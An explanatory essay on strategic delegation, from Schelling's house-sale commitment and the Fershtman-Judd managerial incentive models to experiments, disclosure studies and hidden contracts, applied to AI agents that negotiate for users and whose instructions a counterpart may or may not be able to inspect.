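# Strategic delegation to AI agents whose preferences the other side can inspect

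## Why a negotiator might want a delegate unlike itself

Strategic delegation means choosing someone with different preferences from one's own to negotiate or compete on one's behalf, because the difference will change what the other side does. The person or organisation being represented is the principal, and whoever acts for them is the delegate. When a homeowner hires a lawyer to settle a claim, she is the principal and the lawyer is her delegate. A delegate can also be a hired manager, a union official or, more recently, an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that can plan and carry out a task, such as haggling over a price, with little supervision.

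In bargaining, a principal can benefit from a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. A delegate who rejects deals the principal would have accepted may get a better deal than a faithful one, provided the other side knows about this stubbornness beforehand and cannot get it changed. In other settings, a difference in preferences is usually a nuisance. Employers, for example, pay and supervise people so that they pursue the firm's goals rather than their own.

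The economist Thomas Schelling, who later became famous for his writing on nuclear deterrence, worked out the logic in the 1950s. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces the idea to the many negotiations between allies he had watched. He had joined the Marshall Plan in 1948 and then spent three years in Washington reviewing foreign aid proposals.

### The house and the bet

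Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how the buyer and seller of a house settle on a price. Both prefer any price between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay to no sale. So whatever price one side insists on, the other knows it would have accepted a worse one. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. Yet houses do get sold, and he looked for the explanation in tactics.

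Schelling gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and assumes that the seller would take $16,000 if she had to. The buyer can announce that he will go no higher, but a seller who knows what the house is worth to him has no reason to believe it. Schelling's advice is to make the claim true. The buyer could move his business away from the neighbourhood, so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would be no better off than if he had paid $20,000. It would be better to make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house.

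Without the bet, a price of $17,000 leaves the buyer $3,000 better off, so he would grudgingly pay it. With the bet, the same price leaves him $2,000 worse off, so he would walk away. At $16,000 he gains $4,000 and the bet costs him nothing. If he had bet only $3,000, he would still break even at $17,000, and the seller could push him nearly that high, but any stake above $4,000 rules out every price over $16,000. The seller can now sell for $16,000 or keep her house, and she will accept the offer unless she is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

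The bet is a commitment, meaning a restriction on one's own later choices that is hard to undo. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described this more exactly as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. The bet makes the buyer $5,000 poorer in every outcome where he pays more than $16,000, and he profits because those outcomes then never happen.

A commitment helps a negotiator only if the other side knows about it. Suppose a buyer has bet that he won't pay as much as $18,000 for a house, but the seller never learns of the bet. She holds out for $18,000, as she would have done anyway, and he now has to refuse a house he would have been glad to buy at that price. A secret commitment is therefore worse than none, and Schelling called it a "needless surrender of flexibility". Announcing the commitment may not be enough either, because the other side needs evidence.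 Schelling observed that a man can show that he is carrying a loaded gun but cannot prove it just by saying so.

The buyer's bet is hard to make irreversible, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him from it and say that she will otherwise sell at $16,000. The third party collects nothing at that price, so it gains from accepting any payment. Once it accepts, the buyer can again pay up to $20,000 and the haggling restarts. In Schelling's terms, the bet has merely moved the negotiation to a different person. It binds the buyer only to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has other reasons to refuse. Schelling suggested spreading the bet over many people, so that buying them all off would cost too much. He also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

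Schelling conceded that the example was artificial. Whether a buyer can find a working device depends on who he is, where he lives and whether the courts enforce bets.

### Two uses of a bargaining agent

A delegate is one such device, and it can supply a commitment in two ways. The first is through instructions that nobody can change in time. Suppose the buyer of the same house is an employee of a company whose directors have authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the employee gets that price without any bet, and his own taste in houses is irrelevant. Schelling saw the same structure in American trade and aid talks, where officials bound by an act of Congress could hold a position that officials free to compromise would have conceded.

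The second use is to bring in a delegate with incentives of its own. In Schelling's car insurance example, a private citizen who threatens to sue over a dented door is not very convincing, since a lawsuit would cost him more than it is worth. His insurance company will face thousands of similar claims, so it has to carry out its threats to keep its reputation. This makes the company's threat credible without rigid instructions. A principal can also create such incentives by paying the delegate for carrying out the threat and covering its costs.

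This second use goes well beyond insurance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to Schelling's Nobel prize, mentions central banks. Firms and unions set prices and wages according to the monetary policy they expect, so voters can do better with an independent central banker whose preferences differ from theirs than with a politician who always acts in the current public interest. Schelling's own examples include extortionists who hire sadists to collect the money. He concluded that a rational player may benefit from picking an irrational delegate.

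He also gave a small numerical game that shows the mechanism at work. A rival moves first and picks Left or Right. The principal sees the move and answers Up or Down. A third person, the potential delegate, receives a payoff too. (The names of the moves are new here; the numbers are Schelling's.)

| | Rival picks Left | Rival picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer: Up** | principal 5, rival 3, delegate 2 | principal 0, rival 2, delegate 1 |
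| **Answer: Down** | principal 0, rival 4, delegate 1 | principal 1, rival 5, delegate 0 |

Suppose first that the principal responds to the rival's move herself. If he chooses Left, she would choose Up, which gives her 5 instead of 0 and gives him 3. If he chooses Right, she would choose Down, which gives her 1 instead of 0 and gives him 5. The rival can work this out, so he chooses Right and she gets 1. She would like to threaten to answer Right with Up, since that would leave him with only 2, but he knows she would lose a point by carrying out the threat.

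Now suppose the principal irrevocably hands the decision to the delegate, who does better with Up whatever the rival has done. The rival would get 3 from Left and 2 from Right, so he picks Left, and the principal gets 5. Even if she has to pay the delegate's 2 herself, she keeps 3, three times what she could get by acting for herself.

### Threats worth carrying out

Much of the later research depends on the concept of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates it with two people who can each be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50, and one who turned aggressive would drop to 40, so mutual friendliness is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual aggression is also an equilibrium, because each gets 20 and one who turned friendly would get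 nothing. A game can have several equilibria, and some can be bad for everyone.

Schelling's delegation game also has more than one Nash equilibrium when the principal plays for herself. Suppose her strategy is "always Up" and the rival picks Left. The rival gets 3 and would get 2 by switching, while the principal gets 5 and cannot do better. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on a threat she would not carry out if the rival picked Right. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the moment came. "Always Up" fails this test without a delegate, and the only equilibrium that passes is the one where the rival picks Right. When the delegate makes the decision, "always Up" passes because the delegate prefers Up.

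The delegate therefore makes an otherwise empty threat credible. This argument is logically related to Schelling's analysis of commitment, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also credits with inspiring Selten's refinement.

### Both sides can do it

The seller can use these tactics too. In the house example, she could tie herself to $19,000 just as firmly, and if she does it first, the buyer has to take it or leave it. Schelling imagined a society in which certain words, once spoken, bind absolutely, so the first firm offer wins. But if the two sides deal by post, and each sender is bound on signing a letter that takes days to arrive, both may sign incompatible offers before reading the other's. Then there is no sale, although both wanted one. The same failure could occur in any market where both sides strategically choose delegates that won't budge.

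Schelling noted that in the postal version, the party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other side's commitments cannot reach it in time to deter it. Fear of a deadlock can also keep both sides from committing at all.

### What fixes an AI delegate's behaviour

A principal who delegates to a human can look for a stubborn lawyer or write a contract that rewards stubbornness, but she cannot choose her delegate's exact preferences. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this limit loosens with AI agents, since designers can in principle choose an agent's preferences quite flexibly. They sketch a two-stage game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They warn that this game could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

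A principal would be choosing a configuration, meaning everything that determines how an AI delegate behaves. This includes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Hadfield and Koh describe how developers build on these in layers. A first round of training teaches the model to predict text, and fine-tuning then pushes it towards outputs that human raters prefer or that fit a written set of principles. Filters may alter the model's output. A system prompt, a standing set of instructions that users generally do not see, accompanies every request. An agent also has tools, such as a browser or a payment account, some form of memory, and software that connects these parts.

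Several parties help determine how an AI delegate behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order of authority as OpenAI, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user. *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults that they can change. A developer or user may presumably set a top price of $16,000 freely, but may not instruct the model to threaten the seller with violence.

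In a typical commercial product, control and visibility divide roughly like this:

| Part of the configuration | Who sets it | What the user sees | What a counterpart sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and fine-tuning | The company that trains the model | Usually the model's name | Perhaps the model's name |
| System prompt | The product's developer | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| The task and its limits, such as a top price | The user, within the developer's rules | All of it | Only what the agent discloses |
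| Tools, memory, filters | Mostly the developer | Some settings and documentation | Public documentation, if any |

The last column is thin, and the evidence suggests that it is thin in practice too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what was publicly known at the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents. It has no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and most of the agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. Nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a counterpart might guess the weights, but it could not guess the instructions, where a user would put the top price. The index is indirect evidence about bargaining because it covers general-purpose products rather than specialised negotiators. Still, a seller facing one of these agents today would know less about its mandate than Schelling's seller knew about the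 board of directors.

A user's instructions to her agent are reversible by default. If she tells it never to go above $16,000, she can normally raise that limit a minute later, and a seller who knows this has good reason to wait.

Still, an AI delegate may be easier to inspect than a lawyer. A lawyer's real mandate sits partly in private conversations and in the lawyer's head, and a client who shows the other side one contract may have secretly signed another. Economists, including Michael Katz, later found that delegation loses most of its effect when the contract is hidden. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations had any simple, universal way to commit themselves. An AI agent's configuration consists of files and text, which someone could in principle show to the other side and lock against changes. Inspecting it might provide the visibility that human contracts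 usually lack.

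## How a visible delegate changes a rival's behaviour

Schelling mostly wrote about single bargains. In the 1980s, economists asked whether the same tactic would work in a market, where the delegate is a hired manager and the other side is a competing firm. John Vickers began this work in 1985 with *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, in which managers care about output as well as profit. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) then modelled managers who care about profit and sales revenue. These models can be used to calculate how much a principal gains from a visible delegate, and in some markets the best delegate is a less aggressive one.

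### A manager who ignores part of the cost

Two firms sell the same product. Each has an owner (the principal), who wants profit, and a manager (the delegate), who decides how much to produce. The owners first choose their managers' pay schemes simultaneously. The managers then learn each other's schemes and simultaneously choose their outputs. The price depends on the total output. Economists call this competition over quantities Cournot competition.

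In Fershtman and Judd's model, each owner picks a number a, and her manager tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

a × profit + (1 − a) × sales

Sales here means revenue before costs. If a is 1, the manager wants exactly what the owner wants, and if a is 0, he cares only about revenue. The sum sets his goal but isn't his salary. The owner adjusts the fixed part of the manager's salary so that he expects to earn what he could elsewhere, which means changing a doesn't make him more expensive to hire.

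A manager rewarded on a × profit + (1 − a) × revenue maximises revenue minus a × cost, because profit is revenue minus cost. If a = 0.7, he counts only 70% of the cost of production, so when a unit costs 40 to make, he behaves like a profit-maximiser whose units cost 28.

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each firm's cost is 40 per unit. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units. The price is then 60, so each firm earns 20 per unit, for a profit of 400. These outputs are a Nash equilibrium.

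For other weights, write a₁ and a₂ for the two owners' choices and q₁ and q₂ for the outputs. The first manager's best output, given what the rival makes, is

q₁ = (100 − 40a₁ − q₂) / 2

A lower weight raises his output for any given q₂. The rival's manager has the same kind of formula, so he makes half a unit less for every extra unit he expects from the first firm. Solving the two formulas together gives

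q₁ = (100 − 80a₁ + 40a₂) / 3

and the same for q₂ with the weights swapped. If the first owner cuts her weight by 0.1, her own firm's output goes up by about 2.7 units and the rival's goes down by about 1.3.

Now suppose the first owner sets a₁ = 0.625 while the second leaves her manager maximising profit. The first manager acts as if each unit costs 25. He makes 30 units and the rival's manager makes 15, which brings the price down to 55. The first firm earns 15 × 30 = 450 and the second earns 225. The rival's manager knows that his opponent will make a lot, so his best response is to make less.

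The first owner gains only because the rival's manager cuts output. If he had kept making 20 units, her manager would have made 27.5, the price would have been 52.5 and she would have earned about 344, less than the 400 she started with. Setting the weight below 0.625 would also earn her less. At a₁ = 0.5 the rival would cut output further, to about 13 units, but the lower price would leave her with 444. The 450 she gets from a₁ = 0.625 is exactly what she would earn as a Stackelberg leader, a firm that can commit to its output, here 30 units, before its rival chooses. Changing her manager's goals gives her the leader's advantage even though the two managers act at the same time.

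### When both owners do it

The second owner can also choose her manager's goals. If the first owner sets a weight of 0.625, the second does best with a weight of about 0.72, which raises her profit from 225 to 253. The first owner would then want to adjust her own weight. In this example, the best reply to any rival weight is 0.875 minus a quarter of that weight, so the two weights are best replies to each other only when both are 0.7. Each firm then makes 24 units, the price is 52 and each owner earns 288.

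The table shows the profits if each owner can choose only between 1 and 0.7, with the first owner's profit listed first.

| | Second owner sets a = 1 | Second owner sets a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner sets a = 1** | 400 / 400 | 256 / 448 |
| **First owner sets a = 0.7** | 448 / 256 | 288 / 288 |

The first owner does better with 0.7 whether the second chooses 1 (448 rather than 400) or 0.7 (288 rather than 256). The same is true for the second owner, so both choose 0.7 and end up 112 worse off than if they had both left their managers alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by acting aggressively whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

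Strategic pay benefits buyers, who get 48 units at 52 instead of 40 units at 60. Their consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by 352, while the owners together lose 224. If the firms' costs differ, production also shifts towards the more efficient firm. For example, if the first firm's unit cost were 30 and the second's stayed at 40, strategic pay would raise the first firm's market share from about 62% to 69%.

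When costs are very low, the owners can distort their managers' goals to an extreme degree. With a unit cost of 10 instead of 40, the equilibrium weight on profit would be −0.8, so the owners would penalise profit. Fershtman and Judd prove that the weight approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. At the original cost of 40, it would be about 0.87 with ten firms and 0.97 with fifty. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so she wants a manager who maximises profit. Owners therefore have an incentive to send an unusual delegate only in markets where a few firms watch each other.

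### When a softer manager is better

The advice reverses if firms set prices instead of quantities, which economists call Bertrand competition. Fershtman and Judd consider two firms with similar but not identical products, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers.

Suppose each firm sells 100 − 3p + 2r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and a unit again costs 40. Two profit-maximising managers would both charge 55 and earn 675. If one of them charged more, the other would gain customers and would want to raise his price too, giving up a few of them for a higher margin on the rest. So an owner who wants the rival to raise its price should hire a manager who is inclined to charge more.

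She can do so with a weight above 1. At a = 1.1 the manager maximises 1.1 × profit − 0.1 × sales, which makes him act as if a unit cost 44. If only one owner chooses this weight, her manager charges 57.25 and the rival's charges 55.75. Her profit rises to about 686. The rival's rises more, to 744, because it benefits from her higher price without fully matching it. The rival's owner can earn even more by also choosing 1.1, and in equilibrium both owners do. Both managers then charge 58 and each owner earns 756, which is 81 more than with profit-maximising managers, but this time buyers lose. Sklivas also found that strategic pay moves quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

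Actions are strategic substitutes if more of one side's action makes the other side want less of its own, and strategic complements if it makes the other side want more. Prices are complements, while quantities in the example are substitutes because a larger output from one firm makes extra output less profitable for the other. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, write each side's payoff with a term that multiplies the two actions together. The actions are substitutes if the number in front of this term is negative and complements if it is positive. The number is −1 in the quantity example and +2 in the price example.

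An owner benefits from a delegate who leads the rival to act in the owner's favour. That delegate is more aggressive than the owner when actions are strategic substitutes, because aggression makes the rival back off, and softer when they are strategic complements, because the rival will partly copy the delegate's restraint. Schelling's house sale is closer to the first case, since a buyer who can't go above $16,000 makes the seller lower her demand.

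A principal who misjudges what kind of game she is in could therefore distort her delegate's goals in the wrong direction. Sometimes the right direction differs between the two sides. Fershtman and Judd mention a market where one firm sets its price while the other, for technical reasons, fixes its quantity. The price-setter's owner wants a manager who overproduces, to make the rival cut its quantity. The quantity-setter's owner may want a manager who holds back, so that the first firm keeps prices high.

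### What the result depends on

All these results assume that each manager knows the other's pay scheme before acting. Fershtman and Judd defend this assumption by saying that firms seldom change such contracts, so managers would eventually learn each other's incentives from repeated play. They add that an owner wants the rival's manager to know her own manager's incentives.

The first owner must also be unable to change the scheme afterwards. Suppose she has set 0.625 and the rival's manager has reacted by building a plant that can make only 15 units. Her best output is now 22.5 units, which would earn her about 506 instead of 450, so she would like to tell her manager to ignore sales and maximise profit. If the rival's manager had expected this, he would have built a larger plant.

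The order of moves also matters. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, the economist Richard Ludwick studied managers who choose quantities one after the other. The owner of the firm that moves first wants her manager simply to maximise profit. He can already influence the rival through an output that the rival sees, so distorting his goals only makes him choose the wrong output. The second firm's owner still gains from an aggressive manager, because the first manager has to anticipate the second's response. With the same demand and costs as before, the first firm would earn 200 and the second 300, so strategic pay removes the usual advantage of moving first.

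Fershtman and Judd also restrict the contract to a mixture of profit and sales, which they call a major weakness of their analysis. An owner could instead order her manager to make exactly 20 units, whatever the rival's manager is like. The other owner then gains nothing from hiring an aggressive manager, because the first manager's output won't change in response, and her best reply is to make 20 units as well. A pair of such orders is therefore also an equilibrium, and it gives each owner 400 instead of 288. Fershtman and Judd concede that if owners knew demand in advance, they would probably settle on this outcome.

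Their answer is that owners usually don't know demand in advance. They hire a manager partly to observe the market and adjust, which he can't do under a fixed order. But a manager who is free to adjust to the market will also adjust to the rival's manager, and this makes it possible to manipulate him. Uncertainty explains why owners would use flexible contracts, although some kinds of uncertainty weaken the distortion. If each firm's unit cost varied independently around 40, with a standard deviation of 10, the equilibrium weight would be about 0.74 instead of 0.7, because a single weight has to cover many different costs.

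*Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) models quantity competition between firms whose owners can reward managers for both profit and market share. Like a sales bonus, a market-share bonus makes a manager more aggressive, but it also makes him less inclined to cut output when the rival expands. In the model, owners prefer these contracts to ones based on sales. Competition is less fierce than with sales bonuses, although the owners would still be better off if neither used strategic pay.

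Fershtman and Judd leave out contracts that reward a manager for the rival's profits. They note that such a contract might be illegal, because firms could use it to support collusion.

An owner may not need a special contract if she can hire a manager with the right personality. *Relative Performance as a Strategic Commitment Mechanism* (Miller and Pazgal, 2002) models owners who choose among managers who differ in how much they care about outperforming a rival. The managers know each other's types before they compete, so a manager's personality can serve the same purpose as a pay scheme.

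Fershtman and Judd also sketch how the argument would apply to bargaining. If the two managers negotiated and split the gains from a deal, an owner could guarantee her manager a large payment even if the talks failed. He would then have less to lose from a breakdown and could hold out for better terms.

### Whether people choose such delegates

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the quantity version with 72 students in Berlin, half as owners and half as managers. The price was 60 minus total output and production was free, which gives the same profit per unit as in the example above. Owners chose between a contract based on profit alone and one that added a bonus of 12 per unit sold but lowered the fixed pay so that managers wouldn't earn more on average. The bonus has the same effect as making a manager treat a cost of 40 as 28, so the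 owners faced the two-by-two table above, apart from some rounding.

Huck and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment with 24 students each. In each of 15 "years", the owners chose contracts, everyone learned which ones they had chosen, and the managers then chose outputs of 16, 20, 24 or 28. If one manager had a profit contract and the other had a sales bonus, the theory predicted that the first would produce 16 and the second 28.

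| Version | Owners' choices that were for the sales bonus | Average output of manager with profit contract, facing a bonus | Average output of manager with bonus, facing a profit contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rival throughout, four output decisions a year | 17.8% | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| New rival each year, four output decisions a year | 16.1% | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| New rival each year, one output decision a year | 26.7% | 20.6 | 26.3 |

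Owners rarely chose the bonus, although in theory it was the better choice whatever the other owner did. They didn't learn to choose it with experience. In the version with a new rival each year and four output decisions, no owner chose it in the last five years.

The table also suggests why. In theory, managers with profit contracts should have produced less when they faced a manager with a bonus, but in every version they made more than 20 units on average, which is more than the theory predicts even against an ordinary rival. With the same rival throughout, an owner who alone chose the bonus earned 293 on average, compared with a predicted value of roughly 450. Given how managers actually behaved, the profit contract was the better choice for an owner in all three versions. Huck and colleagues think that the managers disliked earning less than their opponents and would give up some of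 their own pay to hold them back. Ordinary cooperation between owners can explain part of the result, but cooperation in prisoner's dilemma experiments usually declines with time, and here it mostly didn't.

Potters and Yang got a different result with 180 participants in Tilburg. Each principal chose a weight from 0 to 2 for their own payoff in the delegate's objective, and the other principal's payoff got 1 minus that weight. A weight of 1.4, for example, made the delegate maximise 1.4 × his own principal's payoff minus 0.4 × the other's. With strategic substitutes the theory predicted a weight of 1.4, and the average was 1.38. In 74% of cases principals chose a weight above 1, so they wanted aggressive delegates. As predicted, this lowered their earnings, which averaged about 64.5 instead of the 73.5 that neutral delegates would in theory have earned them.

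Delegates in the weaker position fought back in this experiment too, but not enough to make aggression clearly unprofitable. The form of the incentive may also matter, since Potters and Yang's delegates cared directly about the difference between the two sides' payoffs. In *Managerial compensation contracts in quantity-setting duopoly*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues let owners choose between pay based on relative performance and pay based on profit and revenue, and the owners chose relative performance more often.

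With strategic complements, theory predicted that principals would choose a weight of 0.6, which would have made their delegates partly care about the other side. They instead chose 1.19 on average, and about 60% of their choices were above 1. Potters and Yang suggest that principals saw no need to encourage further cooperation because delegates were already more cooperative than their incentives implied. Principals earned about 44.6, almost exactly what neutral delegates would have earned them in theory, whereas soft delegates could have earned them 67.2. The laboratory evidence therefore gives some support to using aggressive delegates but very little to using soft ones.

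### Pay in real firms

Some firms reward their executives for beating competitors as well as for making money. Ritz read the pay reports that listed American companies have to publish, and found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all took market share into account when setting executive pay. General Motors' pay committee described its targets for 2003 as "very aggressive". In June 2005 the company's discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota. Ritz sees the squeeze on car makers' profits as a consequence of such pay schemes, but admits his evidence is selective.

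Broader data support the same conclusion, at least for strategic substitutes. Potters and Yang cite a 2006 study in which Kedia sorted industries by whether firms' sales were substitutes or complements. Where they were substitutes, executive pay depended more on sales and less on profit. For complements, Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, offer a related explanation for a different puzzle, the weak link between executives' pay and performance. They argue that shareholders keep incentives weak because strong ones would make competition harsher.

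None of this proves that owners choose pay schemes to influence rivals, since a firm may compare its manager with competitors simply to find out whether he worked hard. In Ivars (2026), *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, owners can't see each other's contracts and managers may shirk. Whether an owner should reward her manager for outperforming the rival depends on how closely the two firms' results move together. If they tend to rise and fall together, a manager who succeeds while his rival fails has probably worked hard. The type of competition determines only whether it is worth paying for effort at all.

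A change in disclosure rules is a sharper test of the theory because it changes what rivals can see. Potters and Yang describe a 2018 study by Bloomfield of industries where firms compete on quantity. The theory predicts that pay based on revenue will be more common where fewer firms dominate the market, and Bloomfield found this pattern only after a new rule forced companies to disclose how they paid their executives.

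## Why hidden instructions lose most of their force

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract outsiders cannot see does not commit the principal to anything if two conditions hold, although he added that real contracts typically do not meet them. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, took from Katz the idea that disclosure should matter.

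Hidden contracts leave the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes exactly as it would be if the principals played the game themselves, provided two conditions hold. The first is that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a person, so that the principal can get the effort and care she wants without paying extra. The second is that she and her delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Both conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on.

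Koçkesen and Ok (2002) explain in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that when both sides move at the same time and the game has only one Nash equilibrium, the outcome with hidden delegates is the same as the outcome without delegates. Fershtman and Judd's managers, who choose quantities, play such a game, so their pay has a strategic effect only if the rival can see it.

### A rival cannot react to what it cannot see

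If the two firms in Fershtman and Judd's model hide their managers' contracts, the rival's manager chooses his output without knowing what the first owner's contract says. She therefore cannot change his output by changing the contract. The contract affects only her own manager's output, so she wants one that leads him to produce what she would have produced herself against that rival. The rival's manager can work this out, so he prepares for an opponent who maximises profit, and his own owner wants him to maximise profit too. Each firm's output is then the most profitable reply to the other's, so the two outputs are a Nash equilibrium of the game without managers.

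Conversely, any Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when managers play on the owners' behalf, because the owners can always hire managers who share their preferences.

In the earlier example (a price of 100 minus total output and a unit cost of 40), owners whose contracts were visible both put a weight of 0.7 on profit, and each firm made 24 units and earned 288. Now suppose the contracts are hidden, but each manager still expects the other to make 24 units. The first owner can gain by giving her manager a contract based on profit alone. He makes 18 units, the price rises to 58 and she earns 324. The rival's manager still makes 24 because he doesn't know the contract has changed. But the other owner has the same incentive, and both managers know it. The only outputs that neither owner would want to change are 20 units each, which earn each firm 400.

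So these two owners are better off when nobody can read their contracts, because secrecy gets them out of the prisoner's dilemma. In the example where firms set prices, secrecy hurts the owners, because each earned 756 with visible contracts that made the managers less aggressive and would go back to earning 675 with hidden ones.

A hidden contract fails to influence a rival because he would not notice if the owner changed it. Bloomfield points out that this holds even if the rival always knows exactly what every contract contains in equilibrium. Since the owner cannot influence him by changing the contract, she has no reason to distort her manager's goals.

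The reasoning about the secret bet also applies to a buyer who secretly tells an AI agent never to pay more than $16,000 for Schelling's house. The limit cannot lower the seller's demand and may prevent a purchase the buyer wanted, so he would do better to let the agent pay up to the $20,000 the house is worth to him. A seller who thinks this through will expect the buyer to have done so, even if the agent insists its limit is $16,000.

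### Terms that serve another purpose

Katz found that when his two conditions fail, a hidden contract can still commit a principal. Principals write some terms only to make a delegate work hard or to share risk with him. If such a term also changes how the delegate plays against others, it commits the principal as a side effect.

Revenue-based pay is a good example. If a firm's costs vary for reasons its manager can't control, paying him based on profit exposes him to a risk he dislikes, so he will want a higher salary. The owner can save money by basing part of his pay on revenue instead. If she puts a weight of 0.9 on profit, her manager acts as if a unit cost 36 and makes about 22.7 units. A rival's manager who knows the industry can predict a contract like this without reading it, so he cuts his own output from 20 to about 18.7. The owner only wanted to spend less on her manager, but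 she now also earns about 423 before salaries, compared with 400.

She could secretly go back to a contract based on profit alone. Against a rival who makes 18.7 units, the switch would earn her about 4 more, but if it also raised her manager's salary by more than 4, she would leave the contract as it is. The rival's manager can therefore count on her keeping the revenue-based pay, which he could not do if she had chosen it only to influence him.

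An AI delegate has no salary to put at risk and doesn't need a bonus to work hard, so most of the contract terms Katz had in mind disappear. A user who delegates to an AI agent is therefore closer to the conditions of his main result. She has fewer reasons of her own to want an agent whose goals differ from hers, so a counterpart has fewer reasons to expect one.

Some restrictions on AI agents do have an everyday purpose, though. A user might cap her agent's spending because she fears mistakes or fraud. If sellers know that most people set such caps, they may ask for less, even though they cannot see any particular buyer's cap. The strength of this effect depends on how reluctant the user is to raise the cap for a good purchase, and she may not be very reluctant if her agent can reach her by phone in a minute. A rule that she must approve every purchase works in a similar way, particularly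 if she is slow to answer.

Limiting how long an agent haggles to save on computing costs can also weaken the principal, because a patient seller who suspects the limit can wait until the agent has to settle. A model company's hard rules, such as the ban on violent threats, bind the agent whatever the user wants. If the model obeys such a rule reliably, a counterpart can know the agent will keep to it without inspecting anything. These rules are probably the closest of any restriction on an AI agent to a true commitment, but the user did not choose them and they may not suit her.

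### A bargaining game with two contracts

Katz showed that hidden contracts add no new Nash equilibrium outcomes. The quantity game has only one such outcome, so hidden contracts can't change it. Bargaining games often have many. In Schelling's house sale, for example, if the seller insists on $18,000 and the buyer refuses to pay more, neither gains by giving way alone. The same is true of every other price between their limits. A hidden contract might still influence which of these outcomes occurs.

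Koçkesen and Ok study this with a small ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes one offer and a responder accepts or refuses it. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Acceptance of either offer is a Nash equilibrium outcome. But the high offer depends on the responder's threat to refuse a low one, which she would not carry out, so the only subgame-perfect outcome is that she accepts a low offer.

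The proposer has no use for a delegate, because he already gets the most he can. The responder might hire one under either of two contracts. Under the tough contract, the delegate earns a fee for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and nothing otherwise. Under the weak contract, the delegate earns the fee for accepting any offer. Hiring can benefit the responder only if the fee and other hiring costs total less than $4, the difference between the two offers. The table uses a total of $1.

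| | Proposer makes the low offer | Proposer makes the high offer |
|---|---|---|
| **No delegate** | proposer 5, responder 1 | proposer 1, responder 5 |
| **Delegate with weak contract** | proposer 5, responder 0 | proposer 1, responder 4 |
| **Delegate with tough contract** | proposer 0, responder −1 | proposer 1, responder 4 |

If the proposer can read the delegate's contract, the responder chooses a tough contract. The proposer then knows that the delegate will refuse a low offer, so he makes the high one, and the responder gets $4 instead of $1.

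Suppose instead that the proposer can see that he faces a delegate but cannot see the contract. A low offer gets him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer gets him $1 for certain. He therefore makes the low offer if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the contract is weak. There are then two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires a delegate and uses the tough contract at least 80% of the time, and the proposer makes the high offer. In the other, the responder doesn't hire a delegate because she expects the proposer to assume that the contract is probably weak.

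A tough contract therefore guarantees the high offer if it is visible, but only makes that offer possible if it is hidden. A hidden contract is still better than playing without a delegate, since the responder's threat to refuse is no longer empty. Koçkesen and Ok prove a more general version for games in which players take turns. If hiring is cheap enough, a principal can get any Nash equilibrium payoff at least as good as what she would get by playing herself, as long as the other side's strategy contains no empty threats.

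Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, give an example in which a company is thinking of entering a market. It gets 2 if the firm already there makes room for it, −1 if that firm fights back and 0 if it stays out. Fighting is normally not worth it for the established firm, so the company enters. The established firm could sign a contract that makes it pay a third party a large enough sum whenever it makes room for a newcomer. It would then rather fight. The same contract can keep the company out whether or not the company has seen it, but if the company hasn't, it has to believe that the contract exists. (The established firm and the third party must also be unable to tear the contract up easily.)

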